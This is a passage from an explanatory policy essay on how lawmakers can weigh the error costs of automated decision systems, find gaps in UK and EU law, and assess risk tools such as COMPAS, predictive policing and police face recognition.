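To compare the two options, the lawmaker has to assign a cost to each kind of error. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) sets out the standard calculation, which multiplies the rate of each error by the share of cases in which it can occur and by its cost. Suppose a missed fraud costs 50. With no screen, the office misses all 1,000 frauds, which costs 50,000. If the office sends flagged claimants a letter asking for another document, and this costs an honest claimant 1, the errors cost 4,950 + 5,000 = 9,950, so the screen is clearly worthwhile. But if the office immediately stops the payments of everyone it flags, and this costs an honest claimant 20, the errors cost 99,000 + 5,000 = 104,000, more than twice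 as much as having no screen.

The software is identical in both cases, so a rule about what the office may do after a flag could achieve more than a rule about the software. The two kinds of error can also be compared without putting a price on either. The office stops the payments of 4,950 honest people to prevent 900 frauds, which makes sense only if missing a fraud is more than 5.5 times as bad as stopping an honest person's payments.

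### What averages hide

A decision can be right on average and still fail particular people, such as the reliable payers in the postcode where 80% pay late. If late payment counts as default, we can apply the invented costs from the loan example, which were 6 for each wrongful refusal and 4 for each default. Refusing 1,000 applicants from that postcode then costs 200 × 6 = 1,200, while lending to them all costs 800 × 4 = 3,200. Refusal is the better choice even after including the applicants' losses, but it denies loans to 200 people who would have paid on time.

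Better information would help them. If checking a bank statement cost 0.5 per applicant and reliably showed who pays on time, checking everyone would cost 500, less than refusing them all or lending to them all. The threshold formula compares only two options, so someone using it can overlook a third that is better than both.

However, more data will not always settle who is a good risk. Models with similar overall accuracy can disagree about individuals, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. For example, two models can each be right about 70 of the same 100 people but wrong about a different 30. The decision about an applicant may then depend on which model the developer happened to choose.

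Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, measured such disagreement on data about American defendants and reoffending. They used decision trees, models that sort people using a series of simple questions. For 48% of the people, at least one of 500 similarly accurate trees disagreed with the others. In a complete set of more than two million trees, the figure was 52%. One differing tree is enough to count as a disagreement, so these figures do not show that the trees were evenly split on half the people.

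For individual cases, Frohnapfel and colleagues propose a conflict ratio, the share of models that disagree with the majority about a person. It is 0 if all models agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. They recommend that organisations use it to find the most disputed cases and involve a human in them. They also argue that measuring these conflicts could help makers of high-risk systems comply with the AI Act, which calls for information about accuracy for specific persons.

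The problem may be milder in practice. On the Catalan prison data, Singh and Castillo found that similarly accurate models agreed substantially more often than in the theoretical worst case. They propose giving each inmate the lowest risk level that any of these models assigns. This removes the arbitrariness of choosing among the models, but it also involves a judgement about which errors are worse, since prisons would presumably underestimate the risk of more people who go on to reoffend. Earlier research reviewed in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) also found that disagreement tends to be greatest near the cut-off and to affect minority groups more.

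Arbitrary scores do less damage if people do not simply follow them. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Admissions officers saw a score from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random. The models placed over 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, but applicants whose officers saw the more favourable score were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted. The officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and the university did not use the score as a cut-off. If a lender refuses everyone below a certain score, no other evidence can offset an arbitrary score.

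Averages per decision also hide small harms that repeatedly fall on the same people, such as higher online prices for poorer rural customers. Errors can concentrate on one group too, as with the American risk tool COMPAS and its false alarms about Black defendants. So lawmakers need to know the loss per person over time and how it differs between groups.

A program can also repeat one error across thousands of cases. In the 1980s a British medical school with more applicants than it could handle used a program to help select them. The program had learned from the choices of the school's own staff, and it reproduced their bias against women and people with an immigrant background. An applicant assessed by staff at least had some chance of meeting a fairer selector. Programs can spread honest mistakes in the same way. If one official in ten misreads a rule, about a tenth of claimants suffer,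 but if a programmer misreads it, all of them do. But uniform errors are easier to put right once someone notices them, because the organisation can correct the program and reopen all the files.

### Compared with which humans?

Scrapping the medical school's program would have returned selection to the staff from whom it learned its bias. Zuiderveen Borgesius therefore stresses that it matters whether one compares automated decisions with real human decisions, which are sometimes discriminatory, or with ideal ones. A screen that wrongly flags 5% of honest claimants is an improvement if officials used to suspect 8% of them, but makes things worse if they suspected 2%. Often nobody has recorded how many mistakes the officials made. Missing records are not evidence that they did well, which is a reason to find out before replacing them.

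The number of decisions matters as well as the error rate. Officials who investigate 500 claims by hand, and are wrong about 90% of them, trouble 450 honest people. The screen in the earlier example is wrong about 85% of the people it flags, a lower rate, but it flags 4,950 honest people because checking has become cheap enough to cover many more claims.

Testing how people decide with the system's help is also useful, since many organisations work that way. The studies that Lee and colleagues review found mixed results. At a child welfare service in Allegheny County in the United States, the gap between Black and white children in the rate of cases taken up was 9% when staff used their own judgement alongside a risk tool, compared with 20% for the tool alone. But after a bail reform in Kentucky, judges departed from the recommended default to impose harsher conditions more often for Black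 defendants than for comparable white ones. Another study found that people monitoring a system were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. A legal requirement of human review may therefore reduce errors, leave them in place or add new ones.

### Harms that resist a price

If all harms go into one sum, enough small gains can outweigh one grave loss. A large enough saving for taxpayers could then justify detaining an innocent person, a kind of trade-off the presumption of innocence exists to prevent. Jellema acknowledges that some people find it inappropriate to weigh justice, guilt and desert against money or deterrence, and considers the calculation better suited to preventive measures, whose purpose is already utilitarian. Even for these measures, Jellema leaves open whether to count the injustice of treating a harmless person as dangerous.

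Serious but rare decisions pose another difficulty. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) gives the example of choosing a treatment for breast cancer. A number may not be able to express what is at stake, and we can't expect predicted probabilities to match the outcomes in only a handful of cases.

Lawmakers who decline to put a value on these harms still face the trade-off. Courts, for example, convict people without being certain of their guilt, so they accept that some innocent people will go to prison. A reasonable compromise is to first rule out any use that plainly violates a right, such as convicting someone because of a statistical profile, and then compare the harm from errors only among the remaining uses.

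The boundary is blurred because many rights allow restrictions that are proportionate to a legitimate goal. Frohnapfel and colleagues note that proportionality usually depends on context, so it is hard to capture in a technical standard that a system either meets or fails. Error figures are still useful evidence. A judge deciding whether a benefit office may stop payments because of its fraud screen would want to know that 85% of the people the screen flags are innocent.

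## How can you tell whether current law leaves a serious risk uncovered?

Serious harm doesn't by itself show that the law needs changing, because existing law may already forbid the conduct that caused it. If a benefit office unlawfully stops the payments of thousands of honest claimants, they need a lawyer or a more active regulator, and a new statute would only repeat the old one. To answer the third question of the test, the lawmaker takes a specific harm, finds the rules that could apply to it, and works out what would happen if a victim or a regulator tried to use them.

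### Four ways law and technology come apart

Lawyers faced this problem long before computers. Lyria Bennett Moses's *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) compared legal disputes about railways, in vitro fertilisation, genetic testing and computers, and found the same four problems in each.

Sometimes no rule exists because a new technology lets people do things they could not do before. Lawmakers may want to restrict, ban or encourage these activities. For example, nobody needed a law about vehicles on fixed tracks until there were railways.

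In other cases there are rules, but lawyers can't tell how they apply. When a couple in Tennessee divorced, the courts had to decide what to do with their frozen embryos. The trial judge treated the embryos as children and gave the wife custody. An appeal court gave the couple joint control. The state's supreme court then held that embryos were neither persons nor property, and weighed the interests of the two adults. Similarly, when a bank employee nearly always follows the computer's score, lawyers can disagree about whether the decision is still "solely" automated.

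A rule can also be clear but cover too much or too little for its purpose. The Americans with Disabilities Act protected workers who had a disability or whose employer believed they had one. It probably did not protect a healthy person whom an employer rejected because a genetic test showed a risk of future illness, although the unfairness is much the same. (Congress passed a separate statute on genetic discrimination in 2008.)

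Finally, a rule may rest on an assumption that is no longer true. An 1872 California law conclusively presumed that the child of a woman living with her husband was his unless he was impotent. Blood tests later made it possible to rule out husbands who were not impotent, and the state changed the law in 1980. Bennett Moses adds that rules become obsolete when people stop doing what the rules regulate, or when enforcement becomes too expensive.

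These categories overlap. You could equally say that no rule existed in the genetic testing case. But the categories are still useful because they suggest different remedies. A court or regulator can clarify an uncertain rule but may be unable to extend a clear one to cases it doesn't cover.

Bennett Moses also distinguishes gaps that technology creates from gaps that were in the law from the start. Lawmakers often leave a rule imperfect on purpose, to keep it simple or to reach a compromise, but they cannot have made that choice about a technology they did not foresee. Most lists of protected characteristics omit financial status, which is an old gap. Software may worsen its effects, but a lawmaker who wants to close it is reopening a political question and shouldn't present the change as a technical update.

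### Rights that exist only on paper

The four problems don't cover the case of a loan applicant whom a bank's website rejects because of her sex. The law forbids this, but she can't see whom else the bank rejected, so she has no reason to suspect discrimination. The gap is in how the law works in practice, so reading the statute won't reveal it.

A lawmaker can look for gaps by asking whether a victim would notice the harm, could get evidence of it, has a legal claim, and could afford to bring it. If not, would a regulator step in? Victims can drop out at each step, and the losses compound. In an invented example, a system wrongs 1,000 people, one in ten of them notices, a quarter of those can get evidence, and a fifth of those complain, so the regulator receives five complaints. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a sector has no problem.

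### A shop that charges one browser's users more

Zuiderveen Borgesius's web browser example shows how to look for a gap in the law as written. Suppose an online shop sells headphones for 100 euros but charges 110 to people who use a certain browser, because its records show they will pay more. If 2,000 of them buy a pair each year, together they pay an extra 20,000 euros a year.

Non-discrimination law requires a link to a protected characteristic, and browser choice isn't one. A shop's surcharge for users of a particular browser could still be indirect discrimination if, say, 80% of those users were women. Zuiderveen Borgesius assumes there is no such link. In a real case someone would have to check, and the shop may not know the sex of its visitors.

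Data protection law adds duties once the shop applies its general finding to a customer it recognises, for example through an account. The shop must explain in its privacy notice how it uses the customer's data. It may use the data only for purposes it specified in advance or for compatible ones, and may not collect more than it needs. If the practice is likely to create a high risk to people's rights, the shop must also assess that risk in writing. Journalists and researchers read privacy notices even though few customers do, and a data protection authority can demand access to the shop's computers. Since 2022, EU consumer law has also required online sellers to tell customers when they have used automated decision-making to personalise a price.

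Article 22 of the GDPR is unlikely to help a customer who is charged ten euros more for a pair of headphones, since that is hardly a significant effect. The Council of Europe's revised data protection convention contains a broader right to learn the reasoning behind data processing, which does not require a significant effect. A customer could use that right to learn why she pays more, but it would not entitle her to a lower price.

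Neither non-discrimination law nor Article 22 forbids the price difference, though the shop may have to disclose it. This is a gap, but probably not an important one, because customers can change browsers or buy their headphones elsewhere. It would become important if many shops did the same and the browser was common on cheap old phones. Poorer people would then pay more for many things, and few of them could avoid it.

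### AWO's tests of British law

The law firm AWO examined how British law would apply to imagined victims, much as described above. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI policy, commissioned the work after the UK government proposed in March 2023 to leave AI to existing regulators. These regulators would follow five principles, including fairness and transparency, which would have no legal force at first.

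AWO examined three scenarios: an employer uses AI to manage shifts, a lender analyses biometric data (measurements of the body, such as a face or voice) as part of a mortgage application, and the Department for Work and Pensions runs a chatbot that advises people applying for benefits. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) gives AWO's ratings.

| | Shift management | Mortgage application | Benefits chatbot |
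|---|---|---|---|
| Must the organisation meet legal requirements in advance? | Limited | Medium | Low |
| Would a regulator be likely to prevent the harm? | Unlikely | Medium | Very unlikely |
| Could the person discover and prove the harm? | Low to medium | Poor | Poor |
| Is there a legal right to redress? | Medium | Good | Medium |
| Is it practical to use that right? | Impractical | Practical | Practical |

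The mortgage applicant has the best protection, mainly because finance has a free ombudsman and its own regulator with strong powers. But she would struggle to discover the harm, so she might never complain to the ombudsman. The worker may well notice that his shifts have got worse, but equality law helps him only if the cause is a protected characteristic, and for a breach of data protection law he has to bring a civil claim.

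In the scenarios outside finance, protection depends heavily on two regulators that cover the whole economy, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) for data protection and the Equality and Human Rights Commission. AWO judged that they "do not have sufficient powers, resources, or sources of information" to protect people reliably. It added that they had not always used their existing powers, so more powers might not be enough.

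*UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* (Smakman, 2025) summarises a second AWO analysis, which found significant gaps in legal protection for all four kinds of AI assistant it examined: one for mental wellbeing, one that manages purchases and investments, one that gives legal advice, and a companion that discusses politics. Some were gaps in coverage. An assistant is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, so medical device rules probably don't cover one marketed as "emotional support". Other gaps came from uncertainty about how the law applies. If an assistant invents a legal rule and its user loses a benefit claim, it is unclear whether the developer was careless, because the standard of care for such new products is poorly defined.

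Both studies show where the law could fail, but not how often it does. The scenarios are hypothetical and each was built around a harm, so they leave out the many uses that cause no trouble. The ratings are one firm's legal judgement, and another firm might rate as "good" what this one rated "medium". The Ada Lovelace Institute also favours stronger regulation. The 2023 analysis assumed that Parliament would pass a data protection bill it was then considering. That bill lapsed with the 2024 election, although its successor changed the rules on automated decisions in a similar direction.

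### The UK loosens its general rule

That successor, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The UK version still carries the title *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, explains that the new provisions took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

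Under the old Article 22, a lender whose website refused applicants without human involvement had to rely on consent, contract or legal authorisation. It now needs none of these, as long as it has some lawful ground for using the data and provides four safeguards. It must tell applicants about the decision and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

A stricter rule still applies to sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin. To use it, the lender needs either explicit consent, or a contractual or legal basis together with a substantial public interest. The Act also made similar changes for law enforcement, in the part of the Data Protection Act headed *Automated individual decision-making* (2018).

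The new text defines a decision as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". This makes it harder for organisations to avoid the rules by having an employee approve decisions without reviewing them, but the text doesn't specify how much involvement is meaningful. Ministers can specify this for particular kinds of case through regulations, which Parliament must approve, so they can widen or narrow the range of decisions the safeguards cover without a new Act.

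The trade association techUK's *Briefing on automated decision making in the Data (Use and Access) Bill* supported the reform because most automated decisions are low-risk, such as personalising a service or speeding up a login. That is true, but it is an odd reason to change Article 22, which covered only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects and so rarely applied to logins. Initial credit checks, which techUK also mentions, are a better example. The Ada Lovelace Institute had objected to the similar change in the earlier bill because it said a right to contest a decision protects people less than a ban does. This seems right for people who never find out that something went wrong, since the safeguards mostly rely on them to act.

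Either version covers only a small share of the systems that influence decisions. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, reports that in 2024, 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data said they used automated decision-making, as did 10% of large ones. These figures are low partly because many organisations keep a human involved and call their systems "decision support". If that human's role is meaningful, Articles 22A to 22D don't apply, however much the software influences the result.

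The EU has not yet decided whether to loosen Article 22 too, and national governments seem reluctant. For now the EU keeps its ban with exceptions, so the same automated refusal can be lawful in London and unlawful in Paris. A British lawmaker checking a sector for gaps therefore can't rely on the general rule as much as a French lawmaker can.

### From enforcement to prohibition

A lawmaker who has found a gap can close it in several ways. It makes sense to consider them in order, from the smallest change to the law to the largest, and to stop at the first that would work.

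Better **enforcement** is appropriate when the rules are sound but nobody can use them. Zuiderveen Borgesius suggests giving equality bodies and data protection authorities enough money to hire technical experts, and making it easier for researchers to investigate systems that trade secrets now protect. Governments could also use only systems that outsiders can audit. Publishing the code is often not enough, because the effects of many programs appear only when they run with real users and data. Some of these measures would need legislation, but they would not change the rules on what counts as discrimination.

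Guidance helps if people don't know what a rule requires. The ICO's draft *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, published for consultation in March 2026, covers how organisations can tell whether the new British provisions apply to them. A regulator can revise guidance far more quickly than Parliament can revise a statute, but guidance can't create a duty that the law does not contain. It also has little effect on firms that expect no consequences. Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK* found that the ICO and the regulators for finance and communications had published guidance on AI but avoided enforcement.

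If a rule is worded too narrowly or too broadly, an amendment may be enough. American court rules from the 1930s let each side in a lawsuit demand the other's documents, papers, books and photographs. The list did not clearly cover computer data, so the rule-makers added it in 1970.

A **new statute** is worth considering if there is no suitable law to amend, or if existing law puts responsibility on the wrong people. Nineteenth-century American courts often held that railway workers had accepted the risks of the job, partly because they thought workers were best placed to avoid accidents. Power brakes and automatic couplers changed that, because railway companies could now prevent many deaths by buying them. But the companies had little reason to do so, and in 1890 only 16,287 of 94,787 new freight cars had train brakes. In 1893 Congress made safety equipment compulsory and stopped companies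 without it from arguing that the worker had accepted the risk.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) makes the general point that policies work better the more precisely lawmakers identify the harm and who is best placed to prevent it. The organisation that makes an automated decision may not be the one best placed to prevent the harm. For example, a benefit office can stop using a faulty model it bought, but perhaps only the developer can repair it. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned that many British regulators struggle to reach developers.

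Prohibition is the most drastic option. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2025), in *Why, When, and How to Regulate AI*, discusses cases where people object to a machine making the decision at all, however accurate it is. For example, some people want to ban weapons that decide to kill without human control, even if they would follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. Chesterman likewise argues that officials rather than machines should make government decisions about people's rights, because citizens can hold officials to account. A ban can also be a practical choice if weaker rules would be too hard to enforce.

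### Is the risk worth a new rule?

Zuiderveen Borgesius asks lawmakers to act on "important" risks without defining the word. Importance depends on how large the harm is, how many people it affects, whether they can avoid or undo it, and whether it keeps falling on the same people. The browser surcharge is a minor risk by all of these measures if it is limited to one shop. Stopping a poor family's income is much more important, even if it happens to far fewer people.

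Lawmakers also have to decide when they know enough to act. David Collingridge, a British scholar, pointed out in 1980 that a new technology is easiest to control early, when nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, control has become slow and expensive. Chesterman gives the example of a British Royal Commission that in 1906 thought the chief danger of the motor car was dust.

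The precautionary principle allows governments to act against a serious threat before the science is certain. Chesterman thinks people invoke it too readily for AI, since the kind of harm is well understood for most uses. This is true of most automated decisions; for example, we know what happens to a family whose benefits stop. Lawmakers usually don't know the error rate, but they can require the office making the decisions to measure it.

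The alternative is to wait, which can be sensible if the government uses the time to gather evidence. But courts will keep deciding cases in the meantime, and the law may develop around whichever disputes reach them. Collingridge preferred decisions that are easy to reverse, which for a lawmaker could mean a trial period or a rule with an expiry date.

New rules burden organisations, which must learn and follow them and may abandon useful systems to be safe. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, statutes are also "sticky": businesses adapt to them, a compliance industry grows up around them, and even bad ones stay in force. But unclear law can also discourage adoption. The ICO cites a survey in which 34% of larger British firms named regulatory compliance as a top barrier to adopting new tools, and another in which 37% of business leaders had no plans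 to use AI, largely because the rules were unclear. A well-drafted rule might therefore encourage adoption, though surveys of this kind are weak evidence of what firms would do.

A rough calculation can show whether a rule's cost is in proportion to the harm it would prevent. In the invented fraud-screening example, sending flagged claimants a letter instead of stopping their payments at once cut the cost of errors from 104,000 to 9,950, a saving of 94,050. If each of the 5,850 letters cost 10 to handle, the total would be 58,500, so a rule requiring the letter would still be worth having. The headphone surcharge costs customers 20,000 euros a year, and the shop gains the same amount, so a duty to commission a 30,000-euro audit would be hard to defend.

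How specific a rule is affects how long it stays useful. Bennett Moses imagines a law that requires cars to have anti-lock brakes. It would exclude any other brake that works equally well, so a maximum stopping distance is better. But that would still exclude a future car that bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. A duty to "preserve human life" would cover every possible car but give manufacturers almost no guidance. For the benefit office, a rule against stopping payments before hearing the claimant falls between these extremes. It applies whatever software the office uses, and officials can tell whether they have complied.

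### Removing rules that block useful automation

Improving the law can also mean repealing part of it. American radio law gave broadcasters exclusive frequencies because signals on the same frequency interfered with each other. Later technology let several transmitters share a frequency, and regulators have since opened more of the spectrum to shared use.

In September 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public to identify federal rules that unnecessarily hinder the development or use of AI. The request covered rules written on the assumption that a human does the work and rules that are unclear when applied to AI. These closely match two of Bennett Moses's categories. For example, a regulation that requires a person to inspect a machine once a day could prevent a company from relying on sensors that check it every second and catch more faults.

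The request is a reasonable way to find such rules, but it covers only half of the third question because it leaves out cases where AI causes harm that the law fails to address. It is also likely to produce lopsided answers, because a company knows what a rule costs it, while the people the rule protects may not know it exists.

Before repealing a requirement for human involvement, lawmakers need to know its purpose. Suppose an official must sign each benefit decision. If the signature is only meant to catch arithmetic mistakes, software that makes fewer of them is a good reason to drop it. But the software's accuracy does not justify dropping a signature that exists so that claimants can hold someone responsible.

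## What does the test show for policing and criminal sentencing?

Police and courts can take away a person's liberty, so a wrong prediction can do great harm. For the same reason, criminal law already imposes more procedural rules on their decisions, including those based on predictions, than most sectors have.

### What the rules protect at each stage

The presumption of innocence requires the state to treat the accused as innocent until it has proved guilt. The right to a fair trial lets the accused see the evidence and challenge it before an independent judge. Police also generally need grounds to suspect a particular person before arresting them, so a statistic about similar people isn't enough. Public safety is the competing concern, because a dangerous person released by a court may hurt someone.

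The justification for using predictions changes as a criminal case proceeds. A trial decides whether the defendant committed a particular past act, so predictions about the defendant's future have no place in the verdict. At a bail hearing, the judge has to estimate whether someone still presumed innocent will flee or commit a crime, and judges made such estimates long before they had software. At sentencing, the court has already established guilt, but a longer sentence for a predicted crime still punishes the defendant for something that has not happened.

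Views about which error is more serious also shift. Blackstone's ratio treats a wrongful conviction as the worse mistake. For risk assessment, however, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that a missed reoffender is 2.6 to more than 15 times as serious as a false alarm. Under the threshold formula, a court that accepted those estimates would treat defendants as dangerous once their risk passed a threshold between 6% and 28%.

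### Scores, maps and faces

American courts use risk scores to help decide on bail, sentences and parole. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research and find that most of these tools use older statistical methods rather than machine learning. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), for example, simply adds up points for nine factors.

Police use two kinds of crime prediction. Place-based systems mark the streets where crime seems likely, so commanders can send patrols there. Person-based systems rank individuals by their estimated risk of committing a crime.

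British police use three kinds of face recognition, according to Neighbourhood Watch's *Government launches consultation facial recognition technology*. Retrospective recognition compares an image from a past crime with stored photographs. In operator-initiated recognition, an officer photographs someone on the spot to check who they are. Live recognition compares every passer-by with a watchlist, so it affects far more people, nearly all of whom the police have no reason to suspect.

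### COMPAS in Broward County

The best-known evidence about errors concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool from Northpointe (now Equivant). In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answered a questionnaire when they arrived at the jail, and the software turned the answers into risk scores from 1 to 10, without using race as an input. Scores of 1 to 4 counted as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

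ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how its journalists tested these scores in 2016. They obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, excluding traffic tickets and some other minor matters. To compare errors, they used the 7,214 people with two full years of data and treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending.

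| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated medium or high, among those not arrested again (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low, among those arrested again (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those rated medium or high | 63% | 59% |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to get a medium or high COMPAS score. White defendants who reoffended were far more likely than Black ones to get a low score. ProPublica's much-quoted 61% accuracy figure for COMPAS is the share of people rated medium or high who were arrested again. Counting correct low scores as well, COMPAS was right about 65% of the time. Of the people it flagged as likely to commit a violent crime, only 20% were later arrested for one.

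*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) showed that ProPublica had made an error in building its dataset, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error also distorts the last row of the table, but it barely affects the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands.

Northpointe replied that ProPublica had used the wrong measure. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, and that likelihood was roughly the same for Black and white defendants, at 63% and 59%. Chouldechova confirmed that a given COMPAS score meant approximately the same risk for both groups. ProPublica's figures were also correct.

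### Why the two kinds of equality conflict

Suppose a court uses a tool to assess 1,000 people in each of two groups. 500 people in group A will reoffend, and 250 in group B will. The tool flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 250 |
| Flagged, and will reoffend | 300 | 150 |
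| Flagged, but will not reoffend | 200 | 100 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 200 of 500 = 40% | 100 of 750 = 13% |

In both groups, 60% of the people flagged would reoffend, but a harmless person in group A is three times as likely to be flagged as one in group B. To raise group B's false positive rate to group A's 40%, the tool would have to flag 300 harmless people in group B instead of 100. Only 150 of the 450 people flagged in group B would then reoffend, or 33%, compared with 60% in group A.

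Chouldechova gives the general formula. If p is the base rate, PPV the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates, then

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose the people a tool flags as likely to reoffend do so at the same rate in two groups, but the groups' overall reoffending rates differ. The tool's false positive and false negative rates cannot then both be equal across the groups, unless it never flags people who would not reoffend or catches no reoffenders.

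*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores expressed as probabilities. The three conditions are that a score should match the actual risk within each group, that people who reoffend should have the same average score in both groups, and that people who don't reoffend should too. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The result also applies to human judges if they assign risks to people, so the conflict would remain without the software.

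The choice between the fairness measures matters when a high score brings a heavier penalty. If every defendant in Broward County with a medium or high score had served an extra year, Black defendants who would not reoffend would have served about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who would not reoffend. If a high score brought help with housing or drug treatment instead, the same error rates would do much less harm. Lawmakers can therefore reduce the harm by limiting how courts use scores, whichever measure of fairness they prefer.

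The presumption of innocence is a reason to care most about false positives, since they affect people who would have done nothing wrong. But a county could equalise false positive rates between races only by changing the scores or setting a higher cut-off for Black defendants. Openly using a different cut-off for each race is very hard to justify under non-discrimination law in Europe or the United States.

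### Arrests are a poor measure of crime

These figures all count arrests, but many crimes never lead to one. If police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, Black residents who offend are more likely to appear in the records. A score could then match the recorded risk equally well in both groups while overstating the real risk among Black residents.

In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) build on this point by using causal methods to separate bias in the COMPAS data from bias the model adds. They found that common regression models made the racial bias in the data worse. They also dispute the usual claim that making a model fairer must increase the number of dangerous people released. That claim is based on how accurately the model predicts rearrests, but a correction that makes those predictions worse could still make the model better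 at predicting violent crime.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's argument is a good reason not to treat rearrest as an accurate measure of reoffending, but it can't show how much the real base rates differ. They acknowledge that there are no reliable data on who commits crimes, as opposed to who gets arrested. The false positive rates have the same weakness, because some people counted as harmless presumably offended without getting caught. Failure to appear in court is a more dependable outcome to predict, since the court itself records it.

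### What later evaluations found

Risk tools predict reoffending moderately well. One common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't reoffend. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. In a systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, six pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73. In a well-known experiment, members of the public predicted reoffending about as well as the risk tool COMPAS, but they learned after each guess whether they were right. People did considerably worse in studies without that feedback.

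Comparing the tools with judges is harder, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have committed a crime if released. One study partly got around this by using the random assignment of cases to stricter and more lenient judges. Judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. In simulations, a machine learning model built for the study could have cut crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. Another study compared judges with the PSA, a tool that courts actually use, and found that the PSA produced more false positives than the judges.

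Risk scores seem to have little effect on judges' decisions. In the first randomised field trial, with 1,891 cases, judges who saw PSA recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who didn't see them. The result held across races and for both men and women. In Virginia, the influence of a sentencing tool declined over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest judges rely too heavily on the scores. This counts against the common fear of automation bias in court, though nearly all the evidence comes from a few American settings.

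A small average effect can still differ between groups. After the Kentucky bail reform, judges became more lenient overall, but the scores made little or no difference to their decisions about Black defendants, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). This disparity arose in how judges used the scores, so better prediction would not have fixed it.

### Predictive policing can confirm its own predictions

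Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of police paying extra attention to a neighbourhood with many immigrants and an average level of crime. They record more crime there, which makes the neighbourhood look more dangerous, so commanders send even more officers.

In a hypothetical example of this feedback loop, two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 drug offences a year. Police patrol the first twice as heavily, so they record 200 offences there and 100 in the second. If software then divides patrols in proportion to recorded crime, the first neighbourhood keeps getting twice as many, and next year's records will seem to justify this split. If the software instead sends every spare patrol to the area with the most recorded crime, the gap widens. The loop should be weaker for burglary, which victims usually report, than for drug offences, which police mostly discover themselves.

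The evidence that this happens in practice is weaker than the explanation of why it would. In a simulation, the statisticians Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a published policing algorithm on drug crime records from Oakland, California. It would have sent officers repeatedly to areas with many Black and poorer residents, although survey data suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly. A randomised trial in Los Angeles compared days when officers followed the algorithm with days when they followed human analysts, and found no significant difference in the ethnic mix of arrests. The researchers included founders of the company selling the software. The result suggests that the software was no more biased than the analysts, but the analysts may have worked from equally skewed records.

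### When the face doesn't match

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Face recognition software had wrongly matched his driving licence photograph with a blurry image from the shop's camera, and he spent about 30 hours in custody. In 2023 the same force arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, on suspicion of carjacking after another wrong match. Both are Black. Prosecutors dropped both cases.

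In each case, someone had also picked the suspect out of a set of photographs. A human check adds little if it relies on the same resemblance as the software. The software searches for the people who look most like the person in the image, so a witness who then sees one of them among strangers is quite likely to make the same mistake.

Live face recognition also has a base rate problem. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 people, 20 of whom are on the watchlist. The system finds 18 of them and wrongly matches one in every 10,000 other passers-by, producing about ten false alerts. More than a third of the alerts are wrong, even though any one passer-by is very unlikely to be wrongly matched.

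A correct match doesn't always justify suspicion either. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival in London, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their legal restrictions, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Even if all 86 matches were correct, fewer than one in ten led to an arrest. More accurate software would not settle whether public safety justifies the other stops, because that depends on who belongs on the watchlist.

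### What the law covers

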